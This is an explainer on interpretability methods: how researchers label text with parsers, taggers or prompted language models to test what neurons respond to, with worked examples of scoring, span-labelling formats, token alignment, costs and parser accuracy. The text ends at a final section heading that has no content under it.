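# Labelling text with language models instead of parsers and taggers for interpretability research

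## Hypothesis labels and the parsers and taggers that supply them

Interpretability research examines the internal parts of neural networks to learn how they produce their outputs. In work on language models, a common test starts with a claim about one part of a model, such as that it responds to plural nouns, and compares the claim with that part's behaviour on a large body of text. The comparison requires labelling every piece of the text, in this case as a plural noun or not. Researchers have usually taken such labels from hand-annotated corpora, or from parsers and taggers, which are programs trained on those corpora to mark grammar automatically. Some now prompt a large language model to label the text instead.

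### From a claim about a neuron to a column of ones and zeros

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptron layers process each position separately. In this literature, neurons are the units of the perceptron layers. A neuron takes the vector x that represents the current token in its context, computes a weighted sum w·x, adds a constant b and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ. The result, σ(w·x + b), is the neuron's activation on that token.

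One neuron produces a million activations over a corpus of a million tokens. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) treat a neuron as a vector v of activation values over a dataset in their survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*.

To test the claim about plural nouns, a researcher needs a second vector, y, of the same length, with a 1 for each token that belongs to a plural noun and a 0 for every other token. Each entry of y is a hypothesis label, and the rule that can produce such labels for any text is the hypothesis function. The labeller is the person, parser, tagger or prompted language model that applies the rule. The target model is the model that contains the neuron.

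Some hypothesis functions need one line of code. For example, whether a token contains a digit depends only on its characters, so code can check it without error. Plural nouns are harder to label. "Runs" is a plural noun in a cricket report and a verb in most other places, and "sheep" may be singular or plural. Taggers and parsers use the rest of the sentence to label such words.

Even when every positive label is correct, poorly chosen negative examples can lead to a wrong conclusion about what a neuron represents. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) turned parts of speech, grammatical relations, programming languages, occupations and other categories into more than 100 yes-or-no features, each setting one category against all the rest. They then looked for small sets of neurons whose activations predicted each feature. They warn that the choice of negative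 examples can mislead a search for a politician neuron. If the dataset contains only the names of politicians and other people, a neuron that responds to all political content will look like a politician neuron. If it contains politicians' names and random tokens, so will a neuron that responds to any person, because few random tokens name people.

### Grammatical categories on one short sentence

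Most hypothesis labels in this research start from a few standard linguistic categories. The table shows the sentence "Curie discovered two elements in Paris" with the English labels that spaCy, a widely used text-processing library, assigns. The last column gives the hypothesis labels for "plural noun".

| Word | Part of speech | Head | Relation to head | Entity | Plural noun? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
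| Curie | NNP, singular proper noun | discovered | nsubj, subject | PERSON | 0 |
| discovered | VBD, past-tense verb | none | ROOT | none | 0 |
| two | CD, number | elements | nummod, numeric modifier | CARDINAL | 0 |
| elements | NNS, plural noun | discovered | dobj, direct object | none | 1 |
| in | IN, preposition | discovered | prep, prepositional modifier | none | 0 |
| Paris | NNP, singular proper noun | in | pobj, object of a preposition | GPE, geopolitical entity | 0 |

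A part-of-speech tag gives a word's grammatical class and often some inflection. The tag NNS, for example, marks a plural noun. A dependency relation links each word to one other word, its head, and names the link. In "discovered two elements in Paris", "elements" is the direct object of "discovered". Phrase structure groups words into nested units. "Two elements" is a noun phrase (NP) and "in Paris" is a prepositional phrase (PP). Both are inside the verb phrase (VP) that begins at "discovered", and the whole sentence is a clause (S). Named entities are mentions of real-world things such as people, companies and places, and many schemes also include dates and quantities.

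Each layer of annotation supports different hypotheses. "Fires on past-tense verbs" needs only tags, "fires on direct objects" needs a dependency parse, and "fires on the last word of a noun phrase" needs phrase structure. A parser also has to make decisions that a tagger doesn't, such as whether "in Paris" attaches to "discovered" or to "elements" (elements that are in Paris).

Annotation schemes also differ. In spaCy's English scheme, "Paris" depends on "in", which depends on the verb. In Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme shared across many languages, "Paris" depends directly on the verb and "in" depends on "Paris". A hypothesis about "words that depend directly on the main verb" therefore assigns a 1 to "in" under spaCy's scheme and to "Paris" under UD, even when both parses are correct.

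A small mechanical problem is that linguistic labels apply to words, whereas the target model processes tokens. *Stanza* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which describes another widely used toolkit, gives the French example of "des", which is sometimes one word and sometimes a contraction of two, "de" and "les". Language models create the opposite problem when they split one word into several tokens. The researcher then has to decide whether to put the word's label on all of its tokens or only one, and a neuron that fires only on the final token will look different under the two choices.

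### Treebanks and the tools trained on them

A treebank is a corpus in which people have marked the grammatical structure of every sentence. The best-known English one is the Penn Treebank, which Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz described in 1993, when it held over 4.5 million words. A program first gave each word one of 36 part-of-speech tags, or one of 12 others for punctuation and symbols, with an error rate of 7–9%. Annotators then corrected the output. In the phrase "buck up nervous newcomers", for example, the program had tagged "up" as a preposition, and the annotator changed it to a particle because it is part of the phrasal verb "buck up". Annotators marked phrase structure in the same way, by correcting a parser's output.

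The project tested this procedure on four annotators with graduate training in linguistics. Correcting machine tags took them 20 minutes per 1,000 words, compared with 44 minutes for tagging by hand. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 4.1% of words when correcting and 7.2% when tagging by hand. Correcting also led to fewer errors against a separately prepared benchmark (4.0% compared with 5.4%), which suggests that agreement didn't rise only because everyone started from the same machine tags.

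These numbers matter for any study that uses gold labels, which are reference labels that human annotators made or checked. Trained annotators working from written guidelines still disagreed on about one word in 25. Much of the disagreement in the correcting task came from a single text full of placeholders for chemical formulas, which the guidelines did not cover. The tagset also limits what researchers can test. It gives prepositions and subordinating conjunctions the same tag, IN, because the parse tree separates them. Researchers therefore cannot use the tags alone to test the claim that a neuron fires on prepositions.

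Treebanks are slow to build. The Penn project ran for eight years and produced about 7 million words of tagged text and 3 million words with skeletal parses (Taylor, Marcus and Santorini). Universal Dependencies spreads the work over more than 600 contributors. Some of its treebanks were annotated by hand from the start, some were converted from older treebanks, and some are corrected parser output. The collection grew from 10 treebanks in January 2015 to 339 treebanks in 186 languages in November 2025 (*Download UD treebanks*, the project's release list). The May 2026 release has 37.4 million tokens (Zeman 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*).

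Though large for linguistics, that collection is small for interpretability, where a single experiment may run over 100 million tokens. At the speed the Penn annotators corrected tags, part-of-speech tagging alone would take about 33,000 hours for 100 million words. So researchers mostly use treebanks indirectly, through parsers and taggers trained on them.

spaCy's *Training Pipelines & Models* describes how taggers and parsers learn through supervised training. The tagger or parser predicts labels for sentences whose correct labels are known. The training program compares the predictions with the correct labels, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Developers set aside some annotated text to measure how well the trained model performs on sentences outside the training set. The guide warns that a model trained on Wikipedia, where the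 first person is rare, will probably do badly on Twitter.

Qi and colleagues trained Stanza's taggers and parsers on 100 Universal Dependencies treebanks covering 66 languages, and its entity recognisers on 12 datasets. For each word, Stanza outputs a part of speech, morphological features such as number and person, a dictionary form, a syntactic head and the word's relation to that head.

Explosion, the company that develops spaCy, offers an English pipeline called *en_core_web_trf* that gets 98.1% of part-of-speech tags right. Its labelled attachment score, the share of words given both the correct head and the correct relation, is 93.9%. Its F1 score for entities, which balances precision and recall, is 90.2. These figures apply to text like its training corpus, OntoNotes 5, which has several layers of annotation. The corpus also determines which labels the tool can produce. Explosion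 released its transformer pipelines for French, Spanish and German without an entity recogniser because it lacked a suitable corpus with both syntax and entities marked.

The English pipeline is itself built on a pretrained language model, RoBERTa, so it differs from a prompted model more in where its categories come from than in the kind of network it uses. A treebank-trained tool learns a fixed list of categories from thousands of annotated sentences, while a prompted model gets its category from an instruction.

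### Several hundred automatic tests on GPT-2

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of using labels from treebank-trained tools at scale. The researchers took five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each trained from a different random starting point, and looked for neurons that activate on the same inputs in every copy. Between 1% and 5% of neurons met their threshold, including 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one medium-sized copy. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, later found that switching off such neurons disturbs predictions far more than switching off all the others.

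To find out what the neurons respond to, the 2024 team first inspected many of them by eye. They then wrote several hundred automated tests, each one a hypothesis function. Some used properties of the vocabulary, such as whether a token is all capitals or contains a digit. Others used spaCy's parts of speech, dependency roles and morphological features. For each pairing of a neuron's activations v with a label vector y, they computed the variance reduction:

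variance reduction = 1 − [(1 − β) · var(v given y = 0) + β · var(v given y = 1)] / var(v)

Here β is the share of tokens with label 1. The bracket is the average variance within the two groups, weighted by group size, and dividing it by var(v) gives the fraction of the original variance that remains after the split. The score is 1 when the label fully determines the activation, and 0 when the two groups have the same mean activation, so that the split explains none of the variance.

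Suppose a neuron is tested against the label "plural noun", which applies to 10% of tokens. Its activation has mean 2 and variance 1 on plural nouns, and mean 0 and variance 0.25 on all other tokens. The variance within the groups is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325. The overall mean is 0.2, so the difference between the group means adds 0.9 × (0 − 0.2)² + 0.1 × (2 − 0.2)² = 0.36. The total variance is 0.685, and the variance reduction is 1 − 0.325/0.685, or about 0.53.

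The score depends heavily on how common the category is. If the means and variances stay the same but only 1% of tokens are positive, it drops to about 0.13, even though the neuron separates the two groups equally well. Scores for rare and common categories are therefore not directly comparable. The score also can't be used to tell whether a neuron tracks the hypothesis or something correlated with it, such as a final "s". It assumes correct labels too, since a mislabelled token is counted in the wrong group and distorts the means and variances.

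Much of what the tests found was simple. The most common neurons fire on one particular word or word piece. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron fires most strongly on the letter itself and more weakly on tokens beginning with it. One neuron appeared to depend only on whether the previous token contained a comma, so the team reran their single-word tests with every label shifted along by one position and found many more neurons of this sort. With spaCy's labels, they found neurons for negation, plurals and particular verb forms, scattered through the network's layers.

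### Where parsers and taggers run out

Some neurons respond to meaning, such as a topic, concept or kind of context. One fired mostly on places in Canada, another on places in Japan. Gurnee and colleagues remark that such features are "naturally much harder to algorithmically supervise". SpaCy can mark a word as a place but has no label for "place in Japan" or "medical context". As substitutes, the team used the name of the sub-collection each document came from in the Pile, the large text dataset they used, and a set of topics that they extracted statistically and named by hand. They say this left many interpretable neurons undiscovered and uncategorised.

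This gap is the main motive for using language models. Researchers can prompt a model to label text for "refers to a place in Japan" as easily as for "is a plural noun", without first annotating a corpus, though the labels may not be accurate. The available tools also influence what the wider literature studies. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntactic knowledge in transformer models. It found that research concentrates on parts of speech, agreement and parse structure, which it describes as relatively easy to study with current tools, especially in English. Phenomena where syntax meets meaning, such as coreference and ellipsis, have received much less attention. The older approach continues in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), which tests neurons against only four part-of-speech categories.

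Labelling is easy to confuse with automated description, for which interpretability researchers already use language models. In automated description, a researcher shows a model some excerpts with the activating tokens marked and asks what they have in common, and the model outputs a sentence about the neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) prompts a model in this way and then uses a second prompt to split the answer into separate conditions. In labelling, the model takes the sentence as input and outputs a 1 or a 0 for each token. The labeller should never see the activations, because the labels would then no longer be an independent check.

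A description is a hypothesis until someone tests it. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of model components, lists two descriptions of one component of GPT-2 small. GPT-4 Turbo described it as "words that indicate personal names or locations", and GPT-5 described it as mentions of a specific basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. Neither description has a score. To choose between them, someone would have to label a body of text under each description and check which set of labels explains more of the variance in the component's activations.

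## How a language model is prompted to label tokens and spans

Testing a neuron requires a label of 1 or 0 for every token of the target model, but a prompted language model returns text. Producing the labels takes six steps. The researcher defines the category, chooses the unit to label, writes the prompt, extracts the answer from the reply, finds the corresponding characters in the original text, and transfers the labels to the target model's tokens. A mistake at any step can put a 1 on the wrong token, even if the prompted model picked out the right word.

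### Defining the category and the unit

A language model may label cases inconsistently if the researcher's definition leaves them open. For "plural noun", these include "people" (no plural ending), "scissors" (no singular) and "the Alps" (a name). Gladstone, Fang and Stewart (2025), in *Ground Truth Generation for Multilingual Historical NLP using LLMs*, needed more than a page of rules to label Chinese text from 1900–1950. Their prompt lists the permitted tags, specifies the tags for individual words such as 此 ("this"), and ranks six rules for dividing text into words.

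The unit to be labelled is usually a word or a span, meaning an unbroken stretch of text such as "two elements". Word boundaries are a matter of choice in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Fang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Word Segmentation, Part-of-Speech Tagging, and Named Entity Recognition*, had to decide whether "Shanghai Library" was one word or two. Asking the labelling model to label the target model's own tokens is rarely a good alternative, because the two models usually divide the text into different tokens.

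### Tagging, indexing and matching

A tagger or parser attaches its output to each word, but a generative model can only refer to part of its input by producing more text. Researchers have improvised many formats for this. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) sorts them into three strategies. The table applies each one to the sentence "She runs a club that counts runs", in which only the last word is a plural noun.

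| Strategy | Reply | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging: copy the text and mark the spans | She runs a club that counts `<plural>runs</plural>` | The copy differs from the original |
| Indexing: give character positions | `28:32` | The numbers are wrong |
| Matching: quote the spans | `"runs"` | The quote fits two places |

In tagging, a script removes the marks from the reply and counts characters to locate each span. This requires the model to copy the text exactly, but language models tend to correct typos, change capital letters and even fix factual errors as they copy. A single dropped word shifts every later position. Semin and colleagues therefore treat the counted position as an estimate. If the words there don't match, their script searches the whole text and takes the nearest occurrence. They acknowledge that this repair improved tagging's scores.

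Another form of tagging has the model return only the tags, one for each word in order. This is convenient for hypothesis labels because the reply is already a column of ones and zeros. But if the model skips a word, every later label is matched to the wrong word, and the reply doesn't show where the slip occurred. In one study of named entities that Semin and colleagues review, this format did worse than marking up a copy of the text.

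Indexing gives the shortest replies, but it requires the model to count characters, and a language model processes tokens, with only indirect information about how many characters each one contains. When Semin and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for errors in a Czech translation, it returned a span that ended in the middle of a word. It returned one whole word when the starting position was printed before each word of the input. However, the printed numbers interrupt the text and may make it harder for the model to process.

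In matching, a script searches the original text for each quote. The search can fail because the model may change what it copies here, too. One test sentence contained the French place name "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, and Llama 3.3 70B returned "Saint-Gaudens", which the script could not find. Approximate matching can recover some of these cases, but it may match the wrong words. Even an exact quote is ambiguous if it appears more than once in the text, as "runs" does in the example. Some prompts therefore ask for an occurrence number, such as 2 for the second "runs", so the model again has to do a little counting.

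The script also has to parse the reply, which is usually in JSON, a standard format for structured data. In Fang and colleagues' experiment on 208 passages, Claude 3.5 Haiku returned 13 malformed replies and GPT-4o returned none. A researcher should treat a malformed reply as missing data, because filling in zeros would mark real examples of the category as negatives. Many systems can force a model to produce valid JSON, but this has mixed effects on the answers. When GPT-5-mini gave quotes with occurrence numbers, enforcing the format raised its score on a repeated-pattern task from 76.4 to 85.6 and lowered its score on named entities from 79.5 to 76.1. Semin and colleagues suggest that one reason for the losses is that models sometimes write out some reasoning before they answer when the format isn't enforced.

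### How LogitMatch prevents misquotation

Semin and colleagues also developed LogitMatch, which prevents a model from quoting words that are not in the text. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to choose the next token in the reply. LogitMatch blocks some tokens before that choice.

LogitMatch works in three modes. In default mode it blocks no tokens, and the model writes the surrounding structure of the reply. When the reply reaches the field for a quoted span, it switches to select mode and allows only tokens that occur in the input. Once the model has produced one of these, copy mode allows either the token that comes next in the input or a closing quotation mark, which ends the span and restores default mode. In the example sentence, a quote that begins with "club" can continue with "that" or stop, but it can't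 become "clubs".

The working version has to be more permissive because a string can be divided into tokens in several ways. If the input contains "Hello" as one token, the model may write it as "Hel" and then "lo". Copy mode therefore allows any token that matches the beginning of the remaining text. It also has to recognise tokens that combine a quotation mark with other characters.

LogitMatch guarantees that the quoted words appear in the text. They may still be the wrong words for the category, and if they occur twice, the model has to give an occurrence number. The method also requires access to the logits, which OpenAI does not provide for GPT-5-mini.

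### How the strategies compare

Semin and colleagues compared the strategies on four tasks:

- finding people, organisations and places in 7,523 examples from 13 languages
- finding grammatical errors in 504 texts by learners of English
- finding errors in 867 translations from English into nine languages
- finding words that fit a pattern in 1,000 random word sequences, but only where a particular word does or does not stand next to them.

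The experiments used four open models (Qwen3 8B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B), each run with five random seeds, and GPT-5-mini. The score is an F1 over characters, so a partly correct span gets partial credit if its category is right. Scores typically varied by about 0.5 to 1 point between seeds. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B, with GPT-5-mini in brackets.

| Format | Entities | Grammar errors | Translation errors | Repeated patterns |
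|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 73.3 (74.3) | 27.2 (37.4) | 10.2 (12.2) | 40.2 (73.0) |
| Indexing | 19.1 (38.3) | 10.4 (7.7) | 7.5 (8.0) | 34.1 (48.8) |
| Indexing, positions printed in the text | 33.7 (78.9) | 11.0 (27.1) | 7.5 (11.3) | 45.4 (83.2) |
| Matching | 74.1 (79.0) | 12.1 (22.4) | 11.4 (12.1) | 42.8 (48.4) |
| Matching with occurrence number | 73.0 (79.5) | 15.4 (26.7) | 11.9 (12.3) | 70.1 (76.4) |
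| LogitMatch | 73.3 | 17.4 | 11.2 | 40.1 |
| LogitMatch with occurrence number | 72.4 | 21.3 | 11.8 | 68.6 |

Bare indexing is a poor choice. On entities, it scored 54 points lower than tagging with Qwen3 8B and 36 points lower with GPT-5-mini, using the same texts. A researcher who tried only this format might have concluded that the models couldn't recognise names.

Occurrence numbers made little difference to labelling entities, which seldom repeat within a short example. They added between 25 points (Mistral Small) and about 55 points (Gemma 4) on the repeated patterns. Semin and colleagues built the repeated-pattern task as a stress test and note that repeated spans are fairly rare in practice, but such spans are common in interpretability. For example, testing a hypothesis about "that" as a conjunction requires labelling a word that may appear ten times in a passage but be a conjunction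 in only four.

Tagging was the best method on grammatical errors with both models. Semin and colleagues suggest that a model can easily mark the exact error in place, but tends to quote a whole phrase. Quoted spans on this task averaged more than three times the reference length. When quotes are converted to token labels, one that is too long labels every extra word 1. LogitMatch reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and it did not improve results on entities for Qwen3 8B.

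Letting the model reason before it answers can fix many of its counting errors. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 8B's score for bare indexing on entities rose from 19.1 to 69.8, and its score on repeated patterns with printed positions reached 93.5. But the model sometimes listed every character and ran out of its 16,384 tokens before answering. Semin (2026), in *Span Labeling with Decoder-Only Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to seven models and concluded that the best format depends on the task. For single-word categories in ordinary text, printed positions are a good option with a capable model, because the replies are short and repeated words cause no ambiguity.

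### From characters to the target model's tokens

After the script locates a span in the original text, it must find the matching tokens. Counting words doesn't work when two systems divide the text differently. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) gives the example "I don't like pineapples." The treebank splits "don't" into "do" and "n't", which makes "pineapples" item 4 when counting from zero. Another tokenizer splits "don't" into three, which makes "pineapples" item 5, and a third splits "pineapples" into items 5 and 6.

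Character positions are a better common reference. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) describes a way to transfer spaCy's tags to GPT-2's tokens that would work equally well for labels from a prompted model. The script assigns each character its word's number, or −1 if the character is a space. GPT-2 splits "purring" into " pur" (with the space attached) and "ring". The characters in " pur" have the values −1, 3, 3 and 3, so the script ignores the −1 and gives the token the label of word 3. Before assigning these numbers, the script converts the stored tokens back into text and tokenizes that text again. It does this because the dataset comes in pieces of fixed length, and a cut can fall in the middle of a character's bytes, after which the old tokens no longer line up with the text.

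Character positions can also be misleading. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) notes that tokenizers may attach spaces to neighbouring tokens or merge characters differently depending on the surrounding text. Its algorithm tokenizes the text word by word, compares the result with the tokens for the whole text, and keeps only the part before the first mismatch.

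When the target model splits a word into pieces, the label can be copied to every piece, or the first piece can be labelled and the rest ignored. *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025) describes both conventions for training taggers. In a neuron test, ignored pieces must be left out of the calculation, because giving them a 0 would label "ring" in "purring" as not part of a verb.

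Interpretability studies differ on which piece of a split word is best to use. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, studied sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's activations into many rarely active parts. They used the first piece of each word, reasoning that the word's identity first becomes available there and that averaging over the pieces could dilute the signal. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses the last piece, because earlier work suggests that word-level meaning gathers there. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) supports this choice with experiments on twelve models, in which the early layers combined a word's pieces at its last position.

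The last piece seems the safer choice for most tests, since a model that processes text from left to right has not yet reached "ring" when it computes its activations on " pur". *LAMB* (2026) quotes earlier results for Latin that also favour the last piece, though by small margins. Taggers that used the last piece identified 80.2% of grammatical features correctly on unfamiliar kinds of text, compared with 79.4% for the first piece and 77.6% for an average.

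A similar mismatch affects whole words, because the labeller has the full sentence while a left-to-right target model has only the text so far. "Fish" is a plural noun in "Fish swim in schools" and a verb in "Fish the keys out", but the target model's activations on the first word are identical in both. Correct labels, whether from a language model or a parser, will therefore make any neuron look less reliable than it is on words whose category depends on what follows.

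### One request per passage or one per word

Asking about one word at a time avoids all of these mapping problems. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, marked a single target in each request and included the surrounding text. The reply had to repeat the target, so that their software could detect an answer about the wrong word and ask again. Because the target is marked, a word that occurs more than once in the text causes no ambiguity, and a bad reply affects only one label.

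The drawback is cost, because every request repeats the instructions and context. The benchmark used 4.18 billion tokens of input and output for 406,783 labels, or about 10,300 tokens per label. At that rate, labelling every token in a 100-million-token corpus would take about a trillion tokens. This estimate is high for a simple hypothesis because some of the benchmark's prompts contained an entire tagset with many examples. Providers can also store the unchanging part of a prompt and charge less for reusing it.

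In money, the estimated price per label ranged from $0.00002 for the cheapest model to $0.28 for the most expensive. That comes to between $2,000 and $28 million for 100 million labels. (Tichý and colleagues give $500 as the lower figure, which doesn't match their own price per label.)

Labelling whole passages uses far fewer tokens. Fang and colleagues asked for the words, parts of speech and entities of each passage in one request. GPT-4o used about 214,000 tokens for 8,610 characters, or 25 per character. If a Chinese word averages one to two characters, that is 25 to 50 tokens per word, at least 200 times fewer than in the one-word-at-a-time benchmark. At that rate, 100 million words would take 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Having the model quote only the positive examples would reduce this further. Reasoning can reduce the savings, as OpenAI's o3-mini used about 820,000 tokens on the same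 passages.

Semin and colleagues' average entity example has 112 characters and about two entities. By their formulas, labelling it takes a reply of about 165 characters with tagging, 85 with matching, and 32 with indexing. Tagging is most wasteful for rare categories, because the model has to copy out every sentence, including the many that contain nothing to mark.

Parsers and taggers are much faster than any of these methods. spaCy's *Facts & Figures* includes a speed test on 10,000 Reddit comments, in which spaCy's large English pipeline without a transformer processed 10,014 words a second on an ordinary processor. At that speed, it would finish 100 million words in under three hours. On a graphics processor, spaCy's more accurate transformer pipeline would need about seven hours and Stanza about thirteen. When Fang and colleagues compared running times on their passages, GPT-4o took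 797 seconds and most of the spaCy pipelines took about two. Sending a language model many requests at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens it has to process.

Some tests need a smaller corpus. If one token in ten is a plural noun, 10,000 labelled tokens contain about 1,000 positive examples, which is plenty for a first estimate. For a category that covers one token in 100,000, getting that many examples takes about 100 million tokens. The rare, meaning-based categories that parsers can't label therefore need the most text.

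### Labelling a sample and training a small tagger

Distillation can reduce the cost of labelling a large corpus. A language model labels a sample, and the researcher trains a small tagger on those labels to process the rest. In *Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Mulcaire and Madnani (2025) used distillation to label filler phrases in English exams. They checked several language models against a small set of human labels, then trained a smaller model on thousands of machine-labelled examples.

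Gladstone and colleagues used GPT-4o to label 55,000 French literary sentences, 11,000 from each century between the 16th and the 20th. This took about 36 hours. The sentences they later checked averaged 35 tokens, so the whole set held roughly 1.9 million tokens. Labelling 100 million tokens at the same speed would take about eleven weeks. They then trained a spaCy pipeline on the labels, starting from a French language model with 111 million parameters.

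On held-out historical sentences, the new tagger scored 97.2% on parts of speech, compared with 91.0% for spaCy's standard French pipeline. This test exaggerates the gain, because GPT-4o also supplied the reference labels and the new tagger had learned to reproduce its labelling patterns. Gladstone and colleagues therefore corrected the labels of 100 sentences by hand and tested both taggers again. The lead shrank from 6.2 points to 2.6 (95.3% compared with 92.7%). It was still 6.2 points on 16th-century text, where old spellings are most common, but the standard pipeline scored slightly higher on 19th-century text. The new tagger kept a larger lead, 7.1 points, in identifying dictionary forms.

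The hand check also showed that GPT-4o had labelled 96.5% of parts of speech correctly, so the small tagger came close to its teacher. Some of GPT-4o's mistakes were systematic. For example, it regularly labelled "pas", the second half of the French negation "ne … pas", as a particle instead of an adverb. More training data won't correct this error, because the small tagger learns it as a rule. A test of whether a neuron fires on adverbs would then put most instances of a very common word in the wrong group. A script can easily fix such errors once someone has noticed them.

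For Chinese, Gladstone and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash label 10,000 sentences twice, at two temperature settings (temperature controls how random the output is). They kept only the sentences whose two sets of labels matched exactly. This filter removes unstable labels, though it probably also removes many of the difficult sentences. Training spaCy on the remaining sentences raised its accuracy on text in traditional characters from 67.8% to 72.3% for parts of speech and from 33.4% to 44.0% for entities. Both figures stayed low because spaCy's Chinese tokenizer often divided the text into words incorrectly (its F1 was 75.1), and the tagger can't correct those errors.

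A distilled tagger's accuracy also depends on how closely the text resembles its sample. On modern French, Gladstone and colleagues' tagger scored 94.1%, while the standard pipeline scored 98.3%. An interpretability researcher should therefore draw the sample from the same corpus used to record the neuron's activations. For rare categories, a random sample may not be enough. If one token in 10,000 refers to a place in Japan, a sample the size of the French one would contain only about 190 examples.

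## Accuracy on parts of speech and syntax, measured against treebanks

Gladstone and colleagues had to correct 100 French sentences by hand to measure the accuracy of GPT-4o's labels. A treebank already contains corrected labels, so researchers can use it to score a prompted model on thousands of sentences and compare it with a treebank-trained tool on the same text. In recent comparisons, the best prompted models come within two points of the best parsers on Arabic, but trail by 15 to 18 points on English and nine African languages. The English tests used much weaker models, which probably explains part of the gap on English.

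### How the scoring works

A fair comparison uses the same sentences, the same division into words and the same scoring program for every system. Researchers usually give each system the treebank's own numbered list of words, known as gold tokenization. For every word, the system returns the number of its head and the name of the relation between them. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the percentage of words with the correct head. The labelled attachment score (LAS) also requires the correct relation.

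The table scores an invented parse of "Curie discovered two elements there", using UD relations.

| Word | Correct head and relation | Predicted head and relation | Head correct? | Both correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | discovered, nsubj | discovered, nsubj | yes | yes |
| discovered | none, root | none, root | yes | yes |
| two | elements, nummod | elements, det | yes | no |
| elements | discovered, obj | discovered, obj | yes | yes |
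| there | discovered, advmod | elements, advmod | no | no |

Four of the five heads are correct, so the UAS is 80%. "Two" has the right head but the wrong relation, so the LAS is only 60%. Yet a researcher who used this parse to label direct objects would get all five hypothesis labels right. LAS averages over every relation, so it is only a rough guide to label accuracy for any one relation.

### Prompted models and Stanza on English

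*POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (Afridi, Ali and Passarotti, 2026) gives the most detailed English comparison. It tests two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on all 2,077 test sentences of the English Web Treebank, which contain 21,998 words excluding punctuation. Neither model was fine-tuned. The table gives the LAS for each of the six prompting conditions, and for Stanza on the same words with the same scorer.

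| Condition | What the model received | gpt-oss | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Instructions only | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| Fixed examples | The same three parsed sentences every time | 67.3 | 65.3 |
| Semantic retrieval | Three parsed sentences close in meaning | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| POS-signature retrieval | Three parsed sentences with similar parts of speech | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| Chain of thought | One worked example, and room to reason before answering | 70.0 | 61.7 |
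| Critique | A second request to correct the chain-of-thought parse | 70.4 | 63.6 |
| Stanza | No prompt | 88.0 | 88.0 |

Even in its best condition, Qwen got 26.8% of words wrong, more than twice Stanza's 12.0%. The gap is smaller for heads alone, where Qwen got 82.1% right and Stanza 90.7%, so many of Qwen's extra errors are wrong relation names on words attached to the correct head.

The best condition also relied on Stanza. Its tagger first predicted the part of speech of each word in the test sentence. A script turned these tags into a list of 306 numbers, mostly how often each pair of neighbouring tags occurred. The script then compared this list with those of the 12,544 training sentences, leaving out any that differed in length by more than three words or 30%, whichever was larger. The prompt included the three closest matches with their gold parses, but not the tags Stanza had predicted.

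A researcher who has a tagger and 12,544 parsed sentences could simply train a parser. Choosing examples by meaning does without the tagger, at a cost of 1.9 points with gpt-oss and 2.7 with Qwen. (The semantic method had no length limit, so the tags may not account for the whole difference.)

Compared with zero-shot prompting, asking for written reasoning raised gpt-oss's score by 5.3 points and lowered Qwen's by 1.2. Afridi and colleagues ran gpt-oss with its built-in reasoning set to "none", so its scores may understate what it can do. At least 99.7% of replies in every condition followed the requested format, even in conditions where more than a third of the words were parsed incorrectly.

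### Models that lost to blind guesses

Earlier tests of open models gave far lower scores. *Better Benchmarking LLMs for Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing* (Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025) compared 19 models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families with rules that build a tree without looking at the words. On the English Web Treebank, the best rule makes every word depend on the next one and gets 34.4% of heads right. Most of the models did worse, and the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, got 39.7%. On Hindi, no model beat the rule that makes every word depend on the previous one.

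These scores probably reflect the prompt as well as the models. Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model about the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, got 75.7% of heads right on the same treebank when Afridi and colleagues gave it no examples. They gave the model a numbered list of words and asked for a short record for each. Ezquerro and colleagues gave a plain sentence and asked for a ten-column table, and only about two-thirds of Llama 3.1 70B's English replies were well-formed. Differences between the models and in scoring may also contribute.

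*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (Coppola, 2026) reports an even lower score for GPT-4o, which got 12.4% of heads right on a small English sample. Coppola concludes that language models cannot produce exact parses directly. But a score so far below a blind rule suggests a problem with the word numbers or the output format, and later models have done much better with direct prompts.

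### Newer models on Arabic and African languages

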